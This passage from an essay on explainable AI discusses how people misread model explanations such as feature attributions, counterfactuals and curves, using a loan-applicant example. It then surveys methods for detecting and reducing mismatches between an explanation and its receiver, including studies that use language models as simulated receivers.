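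Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand best are also the ones they misread most. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for overconfidence. On the open statements, only counterfactuals clearly differed from the rest. The complete model was among the hardest explanations to understand, yet people were not reliably better at recognising its limits than those of the map or the bar chart. Some wrong answers may also have come from prior knowledge, since not everyone would have managed to follow the instruction to go by the explanation. For example, one open statement held that raising a person's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes, and a participant might have agreed because of what she had read about diabetes rather than what she saw in the bar chart.

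### Leaky explanations

*Explanation Navigator*, a later paper by three of the same researchers (September 2026), looks at how people reach such conclusions. It begins with interviews with nine people who had no formal training in machine learning. An AI system had given an applicant called Alex a score of 31, and he needed 50 for a higher credit limit. The participants saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a set of curves that each showed how Alex's score would change if one feature changed. For each explanation, they said which features had mattered most, whether a given feature had helped or hurt him, what would happen if it increased, and what he could change to reach 50. No single explanation could answer all four questions.

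The participants mostly read correctly what an explanation showed. When it didn't contain the answer, they seldom noticed and worked one out from assumptions about how the explanation functioned:

- Four people used the feature attribution to decide which way a feature should change. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and ought to rise.
- Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones.
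- All nine judged a feature's importance by the size or shape of its curve, and all nine assumed that Alex's curves would hold for other applicants.

The rule about negative contributions would hurt the invented applicant. Her utilisation contributes −0.9 because it is high, so raising it would make her score worse. The rule about curves also fails, because the line for utilisation in the bank's linear model has a slope of −1.8 for everyone, including a customer with average utilisation, for whom utilisation contributes nothing.

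More information didn't reliably help. When participants saw all three explanations together, they tended to stick with a favourite and treat the others as confirmation, or ignore them if they didn't fit. A chatbot that answered questions by showing a suitable explanation did little better, because it never told people what was wrong with their reading of the original explanation.

The paper calls such explanations leaky, after "leaky abstractions" in software, which hide complexity that users sometimes need to know about. An explanation becomes leaky when the receiver needs to know its hidden properties to tell whether a conclusion is valid. Concept leakage is a different problem, which concerns a model's variables. Whether an explanation is leaky depends on the question. (F) is sound if the applicant asks how she could have got last year's loan, but leaky if she asks about the next one.

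The researchers then built a new chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1. It works out what a user wants to know and compares this with a prepared description of what the current explanation shows, how it was produced and what users can't infer from it. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot tells the user why and shows one that can. Ordinary programs calculate these explanations, so the language model doesn't make up the figures.

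In an online experiment, 316 people saw either feature attributions or curves. For each type, one group had no chatbot, one had a restricted chatbot that explained why the current explanation couldn't answer a question but didn't offer a better explanation, and one had the full chatbot. Those with a chatbot used it to explore explanations for two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. For six of these questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

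| Share of these six questions answered correctly | Feature attribution | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that only explains the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

These are large gains, and they carried over to new cases when participants no longer had the chatbot. With the full version, scores on the four questions the explanations did answer also rose, by about 13 percentage points for both types. Those scores would have fallen if participants had simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. People who had used the full version still got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong.

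The test also favoured the chatbot in some ways. The chatbot's prepared descriptions covered misreadings from the interviews, and the test asked about the same kinds, so the chatbot might do worse with mistakes nobody had foreseen. Its users also had instructions to look for what they could and couldn't learn from the explanation, and they spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for those without a chatbot. Some of the gain may come from this practice. No online group had a chatbot that offered a better explanation without discussing the limits of the first, so only the nine interviews suggest that a better explanation alone is not enough. In a sample of 100 questions, the full version chose the right tool 83 times.

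The reported figures aren't fully consistent either. For feature attribution, the paper gives overall scores of 49.3% without a chatbot and 76.0% with the full version, but its separate results for the two kinds of question imply about 44% and 72%. This discrepancy doesn't undermine the main result, though it is a reason not to read much into differences of a few points.

In an exploratory analysis, 77.5% of the questions that users typed went beyond the explanation in front of them. The users had been encouraged to explore, so the share may be lower elsewhere, but it suggests that people often want something the explanation doesn't offer.

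### Who is at fault

Designers can't prevent every false conclusion by adding what an explanation omits, because every explanation leaves something out, and people infer things that even the fullest ones don't state. Xuan and colleagues showed participants an entire decision tree, and people tended to assume that the feature at the top was the most important, though it need not be. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* leans toward blaming the explanation for its omissions when it recommends that designers supply every relevant part of the story, so that receivers have nothing to guess. Adding detail makes sense for a small omission that many people would fill in wrongly, such as the size of the loan in (F).

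If the receiver were to blame, designers should train or warn people, but the evidence for training is discouraging. The students in Ehsan and colleagues' study put more faith in numbers than people with no background in AI did. In Xuan and colleagues' study, better-educated participants were slightly better at recognising what an explanation left open, but neither a technical background nor knowledge of machine learning made a reliable difference, although few participants knew much about the subject. It also seems unfair to call these inferences careless. When we ask a helpful person why something happened, she usually mentions what mattered most, and she warns us if her advice would work only once. The applicant reads (F) as she would read such a person's advice, but the program behind (F) may merely have searched for a small change that reverses the output, so she can't rely on her usual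 assumptions.

*Explanation Navigator* attributes the misunderstanding to the combination of what the explanation represents, what the receiver wants to know and what she assumes. This account fits the evidence best, since the same nine people misread the curves when they asked how important a feature was and read them correctly when they asked what would happen if it changed. It also requires the most of designers, who have to consider the questions a receiver will later use an explanation to answer as well as the one it was meant for. They might pair explanations that correct each other, though the interviews show that putting them side by side is not enough.

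Even if the fault lies in the pairing, one side can still be responsible, because the two are not equally able to prevent the mistake. The bank knows that the size of the loan counts and can find out how customers read its letters, while the applicant can't know what the letter leaves out. If nine out of nine people misread a curve in the same way, anyone who uses such curves afterwards should expect that misreading. Likewise, a bank that knew most customers took (F) as a promise about future loans, and sent it unchanged, would be misleading them with a true statement. But it could hardly be blamed if a single customer decided that nobody should ever owe more than 1,500 euros on a card.

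## How to detect a mismatch

A designer can look for mismatches before building anything, in a draft, and in the finished explanation. A bank, for example, can find out how customers read its letters before it sends thousands of them. No single method detects all three problems (irrelevance, unintelligibility and questionability), so it helps to know what each method misses.

| Method | What receivers get | What the designer measures | Catches | Misses |
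|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and question banks | A case to ask about | Questions and words that recur | Irrelevance | Words that both sides use differently |
| Sorting | Cards with one fact each | Which facts people group together, and which they would let count | Unintelligibility, questionability | Irrelevance |
| Naming | Examples with high and low readings | The names people choose, and their predictions for new examples | Unintelligibility | Irrelevance, questionability |
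| Predicting outputs | The explanation and new cases | Accuracy with and without the explanation | Unintelligibility | Questionability, and irrelevance unless prediction is what they need |
| Restating | The explanation, then a blank page | Whether the meaning survives in their own words | Unintelligibility | Irrelevance, questionability |
| Judging conclusions | The explanation and a list of statements | Acceptance of supported and unsupported statements | Unintelligibility, unsupported inferences | Questionability, and irrelevance unless the list includes their questions |

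### Before building anything

In an interview, the designer describes a loan refusal, lets people ask anything, and records their wording as well as their questions. Someone who talks about "what I owe" may not have a concept of utilisation. A question bank is a list of things that users ask about AI systems. Liao, Gruen and Miller built a well-known one for *Questioning the AI* (2020), using interviews with 20 user-experience and design practitioners. It is a useful checklist, but the people interviewed were practitioners rather than loan applicants. Riveiro and Thill's study suggests that a list can influence people's answers, so it is safer to ask open questions first and show the list afterwards.

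People can't ask about things they have never heard of, so no applicant would think to ask about neighbourhood stability. A sorting task avoids this problem by showing them the facts. Suppose the invented bank gives 30 people a set of cards such as "card balance", "card limit", "savings" and "how often the neighbours move", and asks them to group the cards and name each group. If 24 people put the balance with savings and only 5 put it with the limit, the designer learns that utilisation combines two facts, balance and limit, that most of them don't group together.

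The same people can then sort the cards again, into facts a bank may hold against an applicant and facts it may not. If 26 of the 30 say the neighbours' house moves may not be held against an applicant, the bank has found a questionable concept early enough to leave the variable out of its model. People may judge differently after being refused a real loan.

### Naming a machine concept

Once the designer has a draft, she can test its concepts one at a time. To test the neighbourhood score, she shows people a dozen high-scoring streets and a dozen low-scoring ones, with some facts about each. They write down what the high-scoring streets have in common, then predict whether new streets will score high or low.

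Suppose nearly everyone writes "safe". If few people move house on safe streets, as a rule, these receivers will predict most scores correctly, and the designer may wrongly conclude that they have understood. The new streets therefore have to include safe ones with many house moves and unsafe ones with few, where the two meanings give opposite answers. People who predict well but can't agree on a name, on the other hand, have probably learned a concept they have no word for, and the designer then needs to find one.

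A simpler test is whether people can spot a word that doesn't belong in a group. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues used it in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) on programs that find groups of related words in large collections of documents. They showed people several words from one group and one from outside it. If people can't pick out the word that doesn't belong, the group probably means nothing to them. The programs that best predicted unseen documents did not always produce groups that made sense to people.

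Naming tests also supply what a formal measure of alignment leaves out, namely what a given person can foresee.

### What a receiver should be able to do

A test of the finished explanation requires some idea of what understanding is. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose to define it by what a person can do. They describe six groups of abilities, roughly from the least to the most demanding:

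- recognising what a piece of information stands for;
- assessing whether an output or some other aspect of the system is inadequate;
- predicting what the system will do;
- intervening, by changing the input or the system to get a chosen result;
- explaining how an output came about, on the same level as intervening;
- designing such a system.

A higher ability doesn't always include the lower ones, and an explanation need not give its receiver the highest ability. In Speith and colleagues' example, a hiring system turns down an applicant, April. If she wants an interview next time, she must be able to intervene on her application. If she suspects discrimination, she must be able to assess whether the system used information it should not have. An auditor must also be able to predict whether the system will stay fair. The loan applicant is in April's position, so a designer would test (F)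 by asking her what she should change and (E) by asking whether she has grounds for a complaint.

In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2025) use a coarser division between comprehension (knowing that something is so) and enabledness (knowing how to do or decide something). They consider the two highly interdependent. Still, an applicant who pays her card down to 1,500 euros without any idea why it matters seems to have a good deal of enabledness and little comprehension, so a test of only one would misjudge her.

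Some philosophers object that abilities are a consequence of understanding, not understanding itself. A person might understand an explanation but be unable to put it into words, or repeat it word for word without understanding it. Speith and colleagues reply that they want a useful working concept, not a complete theory, and that parroting doesn't count as explaining, just as a lucky guess doesn't count as predicting. They suggest that researchers ask people to restate an explanation in their own words and make predictions for a range of altered cases. This reply seems right for designers, who can only observe what people do.

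In a prediction test, receivers see new applications and predict the model's decisions. The designer needs a comparison group without the explanation, because people can often guess the output from common sense. For the same reason, the test should include plenty of cases where the model decides differently from a sensible loan officer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) makes a related point about tests of trust, that users who can check an answer themselves don't need the explanation. To find out which sentence of a long explanation misleads people, the designer can split the explanation up, as *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) does when it asks human annotators to judge each small unit against altered cases.

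Restating is better at revealing words with two meanings. The bank might ask the applicant to explain (E) to her sister without using the words "neighbourhood" or "stability". If she says "They think there's too much crime round here", the mistake is obvious. A program that only counted matching words would probably miss it, so somebody has to read the answers.

None of these tests detects questionability, because a receiver can predict and restate perfectly while rejecting the whole basis of the decision. The designer should also ask people how they would argue against the decision. An applicant who answers that her street hasn't had a burglary in years has misunderstood the score. If she answers that she can't help it when her neighbours move, she understands the score but disputes it.

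### Supported and unsupported conclusions

Suppose the bank tests a letter by asking a group of customers to accept or reject twenty conclusions, ten that the letter supports and ten that it doesn't. They accept 80% of the supported conclusions and 70% of the unsupported ones. If the bank had tested only the supported conclusions, it would have reported 80% correct and called the letter a success. But the customers accept most conclusions of both kinds, and the gap of 10 percentage points shows that they can barely tell supported conclusions from unsupported ones.

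| | First letter | Second letter |
|---|---|---|
| Supported conclusions accepted | 80% | 65% |
| Unsupported conclusions accepted | 70% | 15% |
| Gap | 10 points | 50 points |
| Right answers overall | 55% | 75% |

For the first letter, the overall figure is (80 + 30) / 2 = 55%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. When a customer accepts a conclusion from this letter, the chance that the letter supports it is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%. For the second letter, the chance is 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.15), or about 81%. A test with only supported conclusions would have ranked the first letter higher, at 80% to 65%, even though it is the worse letter.

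Even the gap of 10 points might be chance. With 100 independent answers to each kind of statement, its margin of error is about 12 points, and with 1,000 it is about 4. Answers from the same person aren't independent, so a real test would need somewhat more answers. The study by Xuan and colleagues comes closest to this design. It used statements that an explanation either settled or left open.

Writing the statements takes care because an unsupported conclusion can still be true. If the applicant missed the cut-off by 0.6, a balance of 2,330 euros would have got her the loan, but nobody could work that out from (F), which includes only the 1,500 figure. A good list includes some true but unsupported conclusions, because otherwise people could pass just by knowing about banks. It should also include the conclusions receivers most want to draw. If the explanation supports none of those, it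 is irrelevant to them, and the designer can learn this before testing anybody.

A designer can calculate how often a general conclusion about a model holds. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) did this for a program that sorts sentences into positive and negative. In one sentence, the word "memorable" had a SHAP contribution of 0.48. Only 3.1% of words more positive than "memorable" contributed at least as much, so a reader who expected this of such words would usually be wrong. A rule that held 90% of the time would have to allow contributions anywhere from −0.01 to 1, a range too wide to be of much use. More than a third of words like "for" had contributions outside the range from −0.05 to 0.05, so a reader who assumed that the program ignores such words would also often be wrong.

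Zhou and colleagues score each rule on its coverage (the share of words it applies to), its validity (how often it is right) and its sharpness (how narrow a range it predicts). Scoring validity alone would favour rules that are too vague to be wrong. The method shows whether a rule is true of the model's explanations, but not whether a reader was justified in inferring it from the explanation she saw.

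### What receivers already believe

Loan officers need more from an explanation than the ability to predict the model. They have to judge who will repay and when the model is wrong. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, treat these as different things to understand. Let f(X) be the truth about case X, such as whether the applicant would repay, and g(X) the model's forecast. The model's error is then

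z(X) = 1 if f(X) ≠ g(X), and 0 otherwise

An explanation computed from the model alone can help people understand g. Chen and colleagues argue that once people can see the forecast, such an explanation can't further improve their understanding of f or z unless we assume something about their intuitions, meaning what they already know or believe about the task. The explanation comes entirely from g, so it adds no information about the truth beyond what the case and the model already provide.

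Their example is an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string with sport. But it doesn't know what sport is, so it can't tell whether the model is right. A person can, because she knows "basketball" is relevant to sport and would be suspicious if the model had relied on "Tuesday".

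A confidence figure alone can't tell the alien that a forecast at 51% is more likely to be wrong than one at 99%. The alien would also have to know that the model is right about half the time when its confidence is 51%, which is information about the truth as well as the model. Chen and colleagues recommend adding information of this kind, such as how accurate the model is when it relies on a particular feature.

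Receivers' intuitions can also be wrong. In one collection of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" helps a model spot fakes, partly because people who invent a stay in Chicago tend not to name streets or neighbourhoods. Most readers would think the word irrelevant and so distrust a sound prediction. Designers therefore have to find out what receivers believe before showing them anything.

Chen and colleagues ran an experiment in which 242 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 from that person's age and education. Participants also saw a model's prediction and which of the two features it had supposedly relied on. The researchers made up the predictions and explanations to control how well they fitted people's beliefs. In the main group of 136, everyone first said which feature mattered more and whether income rises with each. The researchers had assumed that people would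 pick education and expect income to rise with both, but only 70 did. Without those questions, the researchers would have tested nearly half the group against beliefs those participants didn't hold.

The other 106 participants saw the same features labelled only "A" and "B". They agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% in the main group. Agreement is therefore not a reliable sign of a good explanation, since it was higher among people who didn't know what the features were.

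Among the 70 people with the expected beliefs, agreement was 90.7% when the explanation fitted those beliefs and 83.6% when the model made the same predictions for reasons that didn't fit. So the explanation itself made a modest difference. Agreement fell to 25% or less when the prediction was also the opposite of what they would have guessed, but as Chen and colleagues point out, people might have rejected those predictions without looking at the explanation. The experiment shows that the same explanation can have different effects on people with different beliefs, but it doesn't prove the theoretical result, which concerns what is possible in principle.

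### Felt and tested understanding

People often don't know whether they have understood an explanation, so asking them is the easiest test but not a reliable one. Rozenblit and Keil found in 2002 that people feel they know how everyday things such as zips work until they have to explain them. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Chromik and colleagues later found that people similarly felt they understood an AI model after seeing explanations, but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases.

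In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) measured the confidence and accuracy of 28 participants, who saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. With the explanation, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct answers out of 700. Some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the question a second time, but that wouldn't justify it either.

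The written comments suggest how this happens. People did well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question. Others changed a right prediction to a wrong one because of a plausible detail in the explanation. For example, one participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

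Satisfaction ratings miss mismatches for much the same reason. An irrelevant explanation can be pleasant to read, and a familiar word used with an unfamiliar meaning causes no discomfort. Someone who shares a model's dubious assumptions will also be satisfied, as the judge was with his list of features. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) studies how explanations written by a language model affect people's perceived understanding of XAI charts. It relies on self-reports, so it can't show whether anyone would have passed a test.

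When people rate their own understanding, low ratings are more informative than high ones. An applicant who says she doesn't understand log-odds is almost certainly right. It also helps to record how confident people are in each test answer, because the questions they get wrong with great confidence are the ones to check for hidden mismatches.

### Language models as stand-ins

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as simulated receivers. *ConSim* (2025) used language models to predict a classifier's outputs from concept-based explanations. It presents the results as an approximation that may justify later studies with people but does not replace them.

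*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives reasons for caution. It tested language models as simulated receivers on equal numbers of cases that the classifier had got right and wrong, so always giving the true answer would match the classifier half the time. Yet when given only the task and the category names, with no explanations or examples, the language models matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets, evidently because they made many of the same mistakes. Adding explanations changed little. For a classifier that tells dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one explanation method described "dentist" with words like "teeth" and another with words like "professor", and both got the same average score of 0.712.

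Researchers had tried to prevent this by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1". Poché and colleagues then tested an "explanation" that revealed only which label meant "surgeon" and nothing about how the classifier worked. It beat every real explanation method. Their simulated receivers were fairly small models, with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so larger ones may behave differently.

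Direct comparisons with people are also discouraging. In Hong and Roth's study, a language model's predictions matched those of the human participants about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Explanations raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one, but only 2 for people. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the people saw only a subset of the explanations and the models could apparently decline to make a prediction. Still, a designer who relied on the models would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped people.

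Simulated receivers may also lack the illusion of understanding that a designer needs to detect. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models predicted how a system's output would change, using SHAP values with or without a prose explanation. Accuracy was 53.3% without the prose and 57.9% with it, a difference that could be chance, and average confidence barely changed, from 3.97 to 4.00. The models showed no jump in confidence like that of Hong and Roth's participants, although the tasks were different.

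Studies on subjects other than explanation also suggest that language models simulate people poorly. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found hints of bias and a lack of depth that kept the model from simulating them accurately. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated users of AI agents. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes earlier research with 3,200 people from 16 identity groups, which concluded that language models can misportray such groups and flatten the differences within them. This is a serious problem when using a model to predict how a particular group of applicants will read a letter.

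A more basic difficulty with using a language model to detect mismatched concepts is that it can already use concepts, such as revolving utilisation and log-odds, that applicants may lack. A designer can tell it to play an applicant without those concepts, but she must first know which ones applicants lack, which is what she wanted to find out.

Simulated receivers can still help improve a test before people take it. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), for example, uses invented cohorts of 50 to try out a study that human participants will answer later. The designer of a prediction test could also give a language model the questions without the explanation. If the model gets most of them right, applicants may be able to as well, and she should look for harder cases before recruiting anyone.

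## How to reduce a mismatch

A designer can reword the explanation, add a second one that blocks a likely misreading, or talk with the receiver until they understand each other. The designer could also teach receivers the concept they lack, as Schut and colleagues did with four chess grandmasters, but this is impractical for a bank with many applicants. Any of these remedies can fail, and someone who is good at fitting explanations to people is also better able to mislead them.

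### Choosing an answer for a particular listener

The Rational Speech Act model (RSA), which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, describes how a helpful speaker chooses her words. She considers how likely a listener is to grasp her meaning from each thing she could say, and subtracts a cost for sentences that are long or complicated:

P(u | w) ∝ exp(α · [log L(w | u) − c(u)])

Here w is what the speaker wants to convey, u is a possible utterance, L(w | u) is the probability the listener assigns to w after hearing u, and c(u) is the cost of u. α is how strongly she favours the best utterance. If there are no costs and α is 1, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so she picks each utterance in proportion to the listener's chance of understanding it.

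Suppose a loan adviser wants to explain that card debt caused the decision, and can give either (B), about utilisation and log-odds, or (F), about a balance of 1,500 euros. An expert would identify the cause with certainty from either answer, so the adviser picks each half the time. A layperson cannot understand (B) and would have a 0.25 chance of guessing the cause from four equally likely ones, but she would identify it with certainty from (F). The adviser therefore picks (F) with probability 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

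The adviser still picks (B) for the layperson one time in five, because the model is meant to describe real speakers, who don't always find the best words. With a weight of 4, the adviser would pick (F) 99.6% of the time. If, at the original weight, (F) gets a penalty of 0.5 relative to (B) because it takes longer to work out, the adviser picks (B) for the expert 62% of the time but still picks (F) for the layperson 71% of the time. This reasonably explains why jargon suits colleagues and not customers. The hard part for a designer is finding the 0.25, which takes a test with real receivers.

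The model also covers what listeners infer from a speaker's choice of words. *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication* (Teneggi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Bob, who is thinking of one of three friends. One has glasses and a hat, one has only glasses, and one has neither. If Bob says "my friend with glasses", Alice will think of the one with only glasses, because otherwise he would have mentioned the hat. Suppose he can only say "glasses" or "hat" and the weight is 1. He would then say "hat" two times out of three when he means the friend with both, so when he says "glasses", Alice should be 75% sure that he means the friend with only glasses.

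Loan applicants can reason about (F) in the same way. An applicant might assume that the bank would have mentioned a missed payment if it had counted for more. Designers who want such inferences to be right have to select explanations as a helpful person would, instead of reporting any small change that reverses the decision.

Listeners sometimes need something other than a cause. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that explanations of how to do something should help listeners make the right decisions, and notes that fluent explanations can still be causally wrong. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) judges an explanation by how much it raises the listener's expected utility, which is roughly how well she can expect her decisions to turn out. By this measure, (F) has no value for an applicant who had already decided to pay off her card,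 even though it explains why the bank refused her. The measure seems too strict, unless her decisions include whether to complain.

### Explanations trained on a listener

Teneggi and colleagues turned RSA into a method for explaining image classifiers. A "speaker" program chooses a few claims about a picture from a fixed list, such as "yellow belly". A "listener" program sees only these claims and guesses the classifier's label. The researchers rank possible explanations by

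score = fidelity + α · log P(label | claims)

where fidelity is roughly the share of claims that are true of the picture, and the second term rewards explanations that lead the listener to the right label. They train the speaker on pairs of explanations, one ranked above the other. In principle people could supply these preferences, and nobody would have to model the listener at all.

With α at 0.2, the software listeners recovered the classifier's label much more often than with a speaker that considered only fidelity:

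| Pictures | Claims per explanation | Fidelity only | Trained for the listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 200 species | 6 | 13.5% | 52.8% |
| Common objects, 300 kinds | 12 | 33.7% | 67.1% |
| Chest X-rays, 2 labels | 4 | 84.6% | 98.7% |

They also tested the bird explanations on 40 people, who learned to recognise five species and then had to identify birds from the claims alone. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Training the explanations for a listener improved overall accuracy, especially when the speaker had adapted to a listener who prefers claims about a bird's head, colour and patterns. The researchers had assumed most people would find bills, tails and body shapes harder to judge.

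The results for single species are less consistent. For the American goldfinch, people were right 6% of the time with the fidelity-only speaker, 52% with the trained one and 79% with the one that also avoided bills, tails and shapes. The fidelity-only speaker's claims included a black eye and a solid belly but not the bird's yellow color. For Wilson's warbler, the figures were 44%, 60% and 36%. Claims about the bill helped people identify this species, and the last speaker left them out. The software listener identified the warbler 96% of the time from that speaker's claims, so it was a poor guide to what people would understand. The species were also chosen because the software listeners identified them well, so people might do worse with others.

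For the X-rays, Teneggi and colleagues simulated two listeners, a doctor who prefers medical findings and a patient who prefers plain descriptions. Both were programs that became less certain when claims came from the wrong vocabulary. The speaker learned to use the right vocabulary for each, and the listeners remained as accurate as before. The experiment shows that a speaker can learn a listener's preference, but it does not show that real patients would understand the explanations.

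A more serious problem is that fidelity here measures only whether the explanation is true of the picture. "Yellow belly" counts as true if the bird has a yellow belly, even if the classifier responded to the leaves behind the bird. Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later versions could count only concepts that affect the classifier's prediction.

Under this formula, a false claim can raise the score. Six true claims have a fidelity of 1, and if they give the listener only a 10% chance of finding the label, the score is 1 + 0.2 × ln 0.1 ≈ 0.54. Replacing one of them with a false claim that makes the listener certain of the label raises the score to 5/6 ≈ 0.83. For the X-rays, the fidelity-only speaker made more accurate claims than the trained speaker.

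### Borrowed words and shared vocabularies

People in conversation tend to adopt each other's words, which is called lexical alignment. In *The Role of Lexical Alignment in Human Understanding of Explanations by Conversational Agents*, Srivastava, Theune and Catala (2023) tested whether a chatbot explains things better when it does this. Their dataset contains responses from 179 people. Some talked with a chatbot that matched their wording as it explained a set of causes and effects, some talked with one that didn't, and some had no dialogue.

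Srivastava and colleagues found that people who used a chatbot that matched their words remembered more than either of the other groups. They also did better on yes-or-no questions that required inference. The gain in understanding, as opposed to memory, comes from those questions, although the researchers also used fill-in-the-blank and "what" questions. A chatbot designed not to match its user's words may be worse than an ordinary one, which would make matching look more useful than it is.

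Alignment may also make a conversation less demanding. In *Talk to me on my level linguistic alignment for chatbots*, an online study with 75 people, users felt less frustrated and reported a lower workload when a chatbot imitated their style. The study covered chatbots in general rather than explanations.

Using a receiver's own word helps only if she means the right thing by it. Suppose the applicant calls her neighbourhood stability score "how safe my street is". If a chatbot adopted her phrase, it would reinforce her mistake. The conversation would go smoothly, but she would still think the score was about burglaries.

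A more careful approach is to settle the vocabulary in advance. In *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, Confalonieri and Guizzardi recommend ontologies, which are formal descriptions of a field's concepts and how they are related. A program can use an ontology to replace a specific concept with a more general one. The paper cites a method that used one to put more general concepts into decision trees about loans, and reports that this made the trees easier for people to understand.

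They also give two versions of one diagnosis. The doctor's version mentions asymptomatic chest pain, an upsloping peak segment and an 89% probability of a heart attack. The patient's version replaces the two findings with "high blood pressure" and the probability with "high". The ontology in the example allows the first replacement because it defines high blood pressure as the combination of those findings. But a patient would take the phrase to mean what a blood pressure monitor shows. If she measured hers at home and it was normal, she might conclude that the system had the wrong data. The ontology also classes any probability up to 50% as low risk, so a patient with a 45% chance of a heart attack could read that her risk was low.

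This is only an illustration, and specialists would presumably write better definitions for a real system, but it shows how a plainer word can make an accurate statement misleading. Confalonieri and Guizzardi warn that people must supervise the matching of a model's features to an ontology, that the ontology may itself need explaining, and that there is no agreed way to measure how well people understand the results.

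### Adding a second explanation

Even an explanation in familiar words can lead to a false conclusion. For example, the applicant may conclude from (F) that her card was the main problem when an old missed payment counted for more. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations so that each gives the information people tend to get wrong when they read the other.

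The designer lists what the first explanation states and what it leaves open, finds the gap that people are most likely to fill wrongly, and chooses a second explanation that fills it. The second explanation may be broader or more detailed than the first. It should repeat little of the first but share enough with it for people to connect the two.

In their main example, a feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributes most to a man's predicted risk of a heart attack. He may conclude that lowering his cholesterol is enough. A counterfactual explanation shows that slightly lower blood pressure together with more exercise would change the prediction, but on its own it suggests that those two factors matter most. If he sees both explanations, he can use each to correct the mistake he might make from the other alone. For the applicant, the bank could add to (F): "An old missed payment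 counted against you more than your card debt did, but a lower balance would have been enough."

Xuan and colleagues consider two simpler remedies inadequate. A disclaimer can't list everything an explanation leaves open, and people who explore a model freely may never come across what they need to know. To help designers choose a pair, they define the information gained from explanation Y by someone who already has X:

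IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y, and I(X; Y) is the amount that explanations X and Y share. If we measured information by counting features, a list of the three largest contributions would share one feature with (F) and add two. Answer (D), the table of 214 contributions, would add 213 and score far higher. Xuan and colleagues avoid this by having H grow more slowly as an explanation gets longer, but they don't specify the rate, so their measures work better as a checklist than as a way to calculate the best pair.

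They left user studies to future work. The interviews for *Explanation Navigator* suggest that putting explanations side by side is not enough, so a second explanation probably needs a sentence saying which mistake it corrects.

A designer can also choose what to leave out of an explanation so that people infer the missing parts correctly. *What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026) describes a tool whose explanations did not make this possible. Since 2020 the Swedish public employment service has had an AI system that recommends what support a jobseeker should get. It lists ten factors behind each assessment, such as city of residence and length of unemployment, but not how they contributed. One caseworker said that you "cannot really figure out why one got that decision".

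Berman studied how people explain their judgements to each other and found that they often leave a premise unstated. For example, "Your score is low because you use 80% of your card limit" leaves the listener to supply "Using more of the limit lowers the score." He developed a way to generate such explanations from generalised linear models so that the unstated premises are true of the model. The invented bank's model is a generalised linear model, and the weight of −1.8 applies at every level of utilisation, so the unstated premise holds for every customer.

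In a workshop, orthopaedic surgeons found explanations of this kind informative and could interpret them correctly. This is encouraging, but the test was small and the participants were experts. The method would also be harder to apply to a neural network that penalised both very high and very low card use, because the premise the listener supplied would then be false for some customers.

### Repairing a concept in conversation

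Sometimes neither side knows in advance where the mismatch is. Subramonyam and colleagues describe "alignment moves", which are things people or AI systems can do to find and repair a difference between their concepts. In one of their examples, an AI system writes quiz questions about a textbook passage that a teacher has chosen, and the questions miss the point. Perhaps the two have different ideas of what is important in the passage. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest four moves:

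1. The system presents its working definition of "important", which might include how often a name occurs, where a statement appears and how unusual its words are.
2. The teacher removes the parts that should not count, such as how often a name occurs.
3. The teacher asks the system to imagine what a student must understand to apply energy transfer to a new problem. This may add causal relations to the definition.
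4. The teacher gives causal relations more weight, and the system writes new questions.

Either side can reject a move or propose another, and they can stop once the remaining difference no longer matters for the task. The best move depends on how precisely they have located the problem. If the teacher only feels that something is off, she needs a question or an example that reveals more, because correcting the system too early may change parts of its definition that were already fine.

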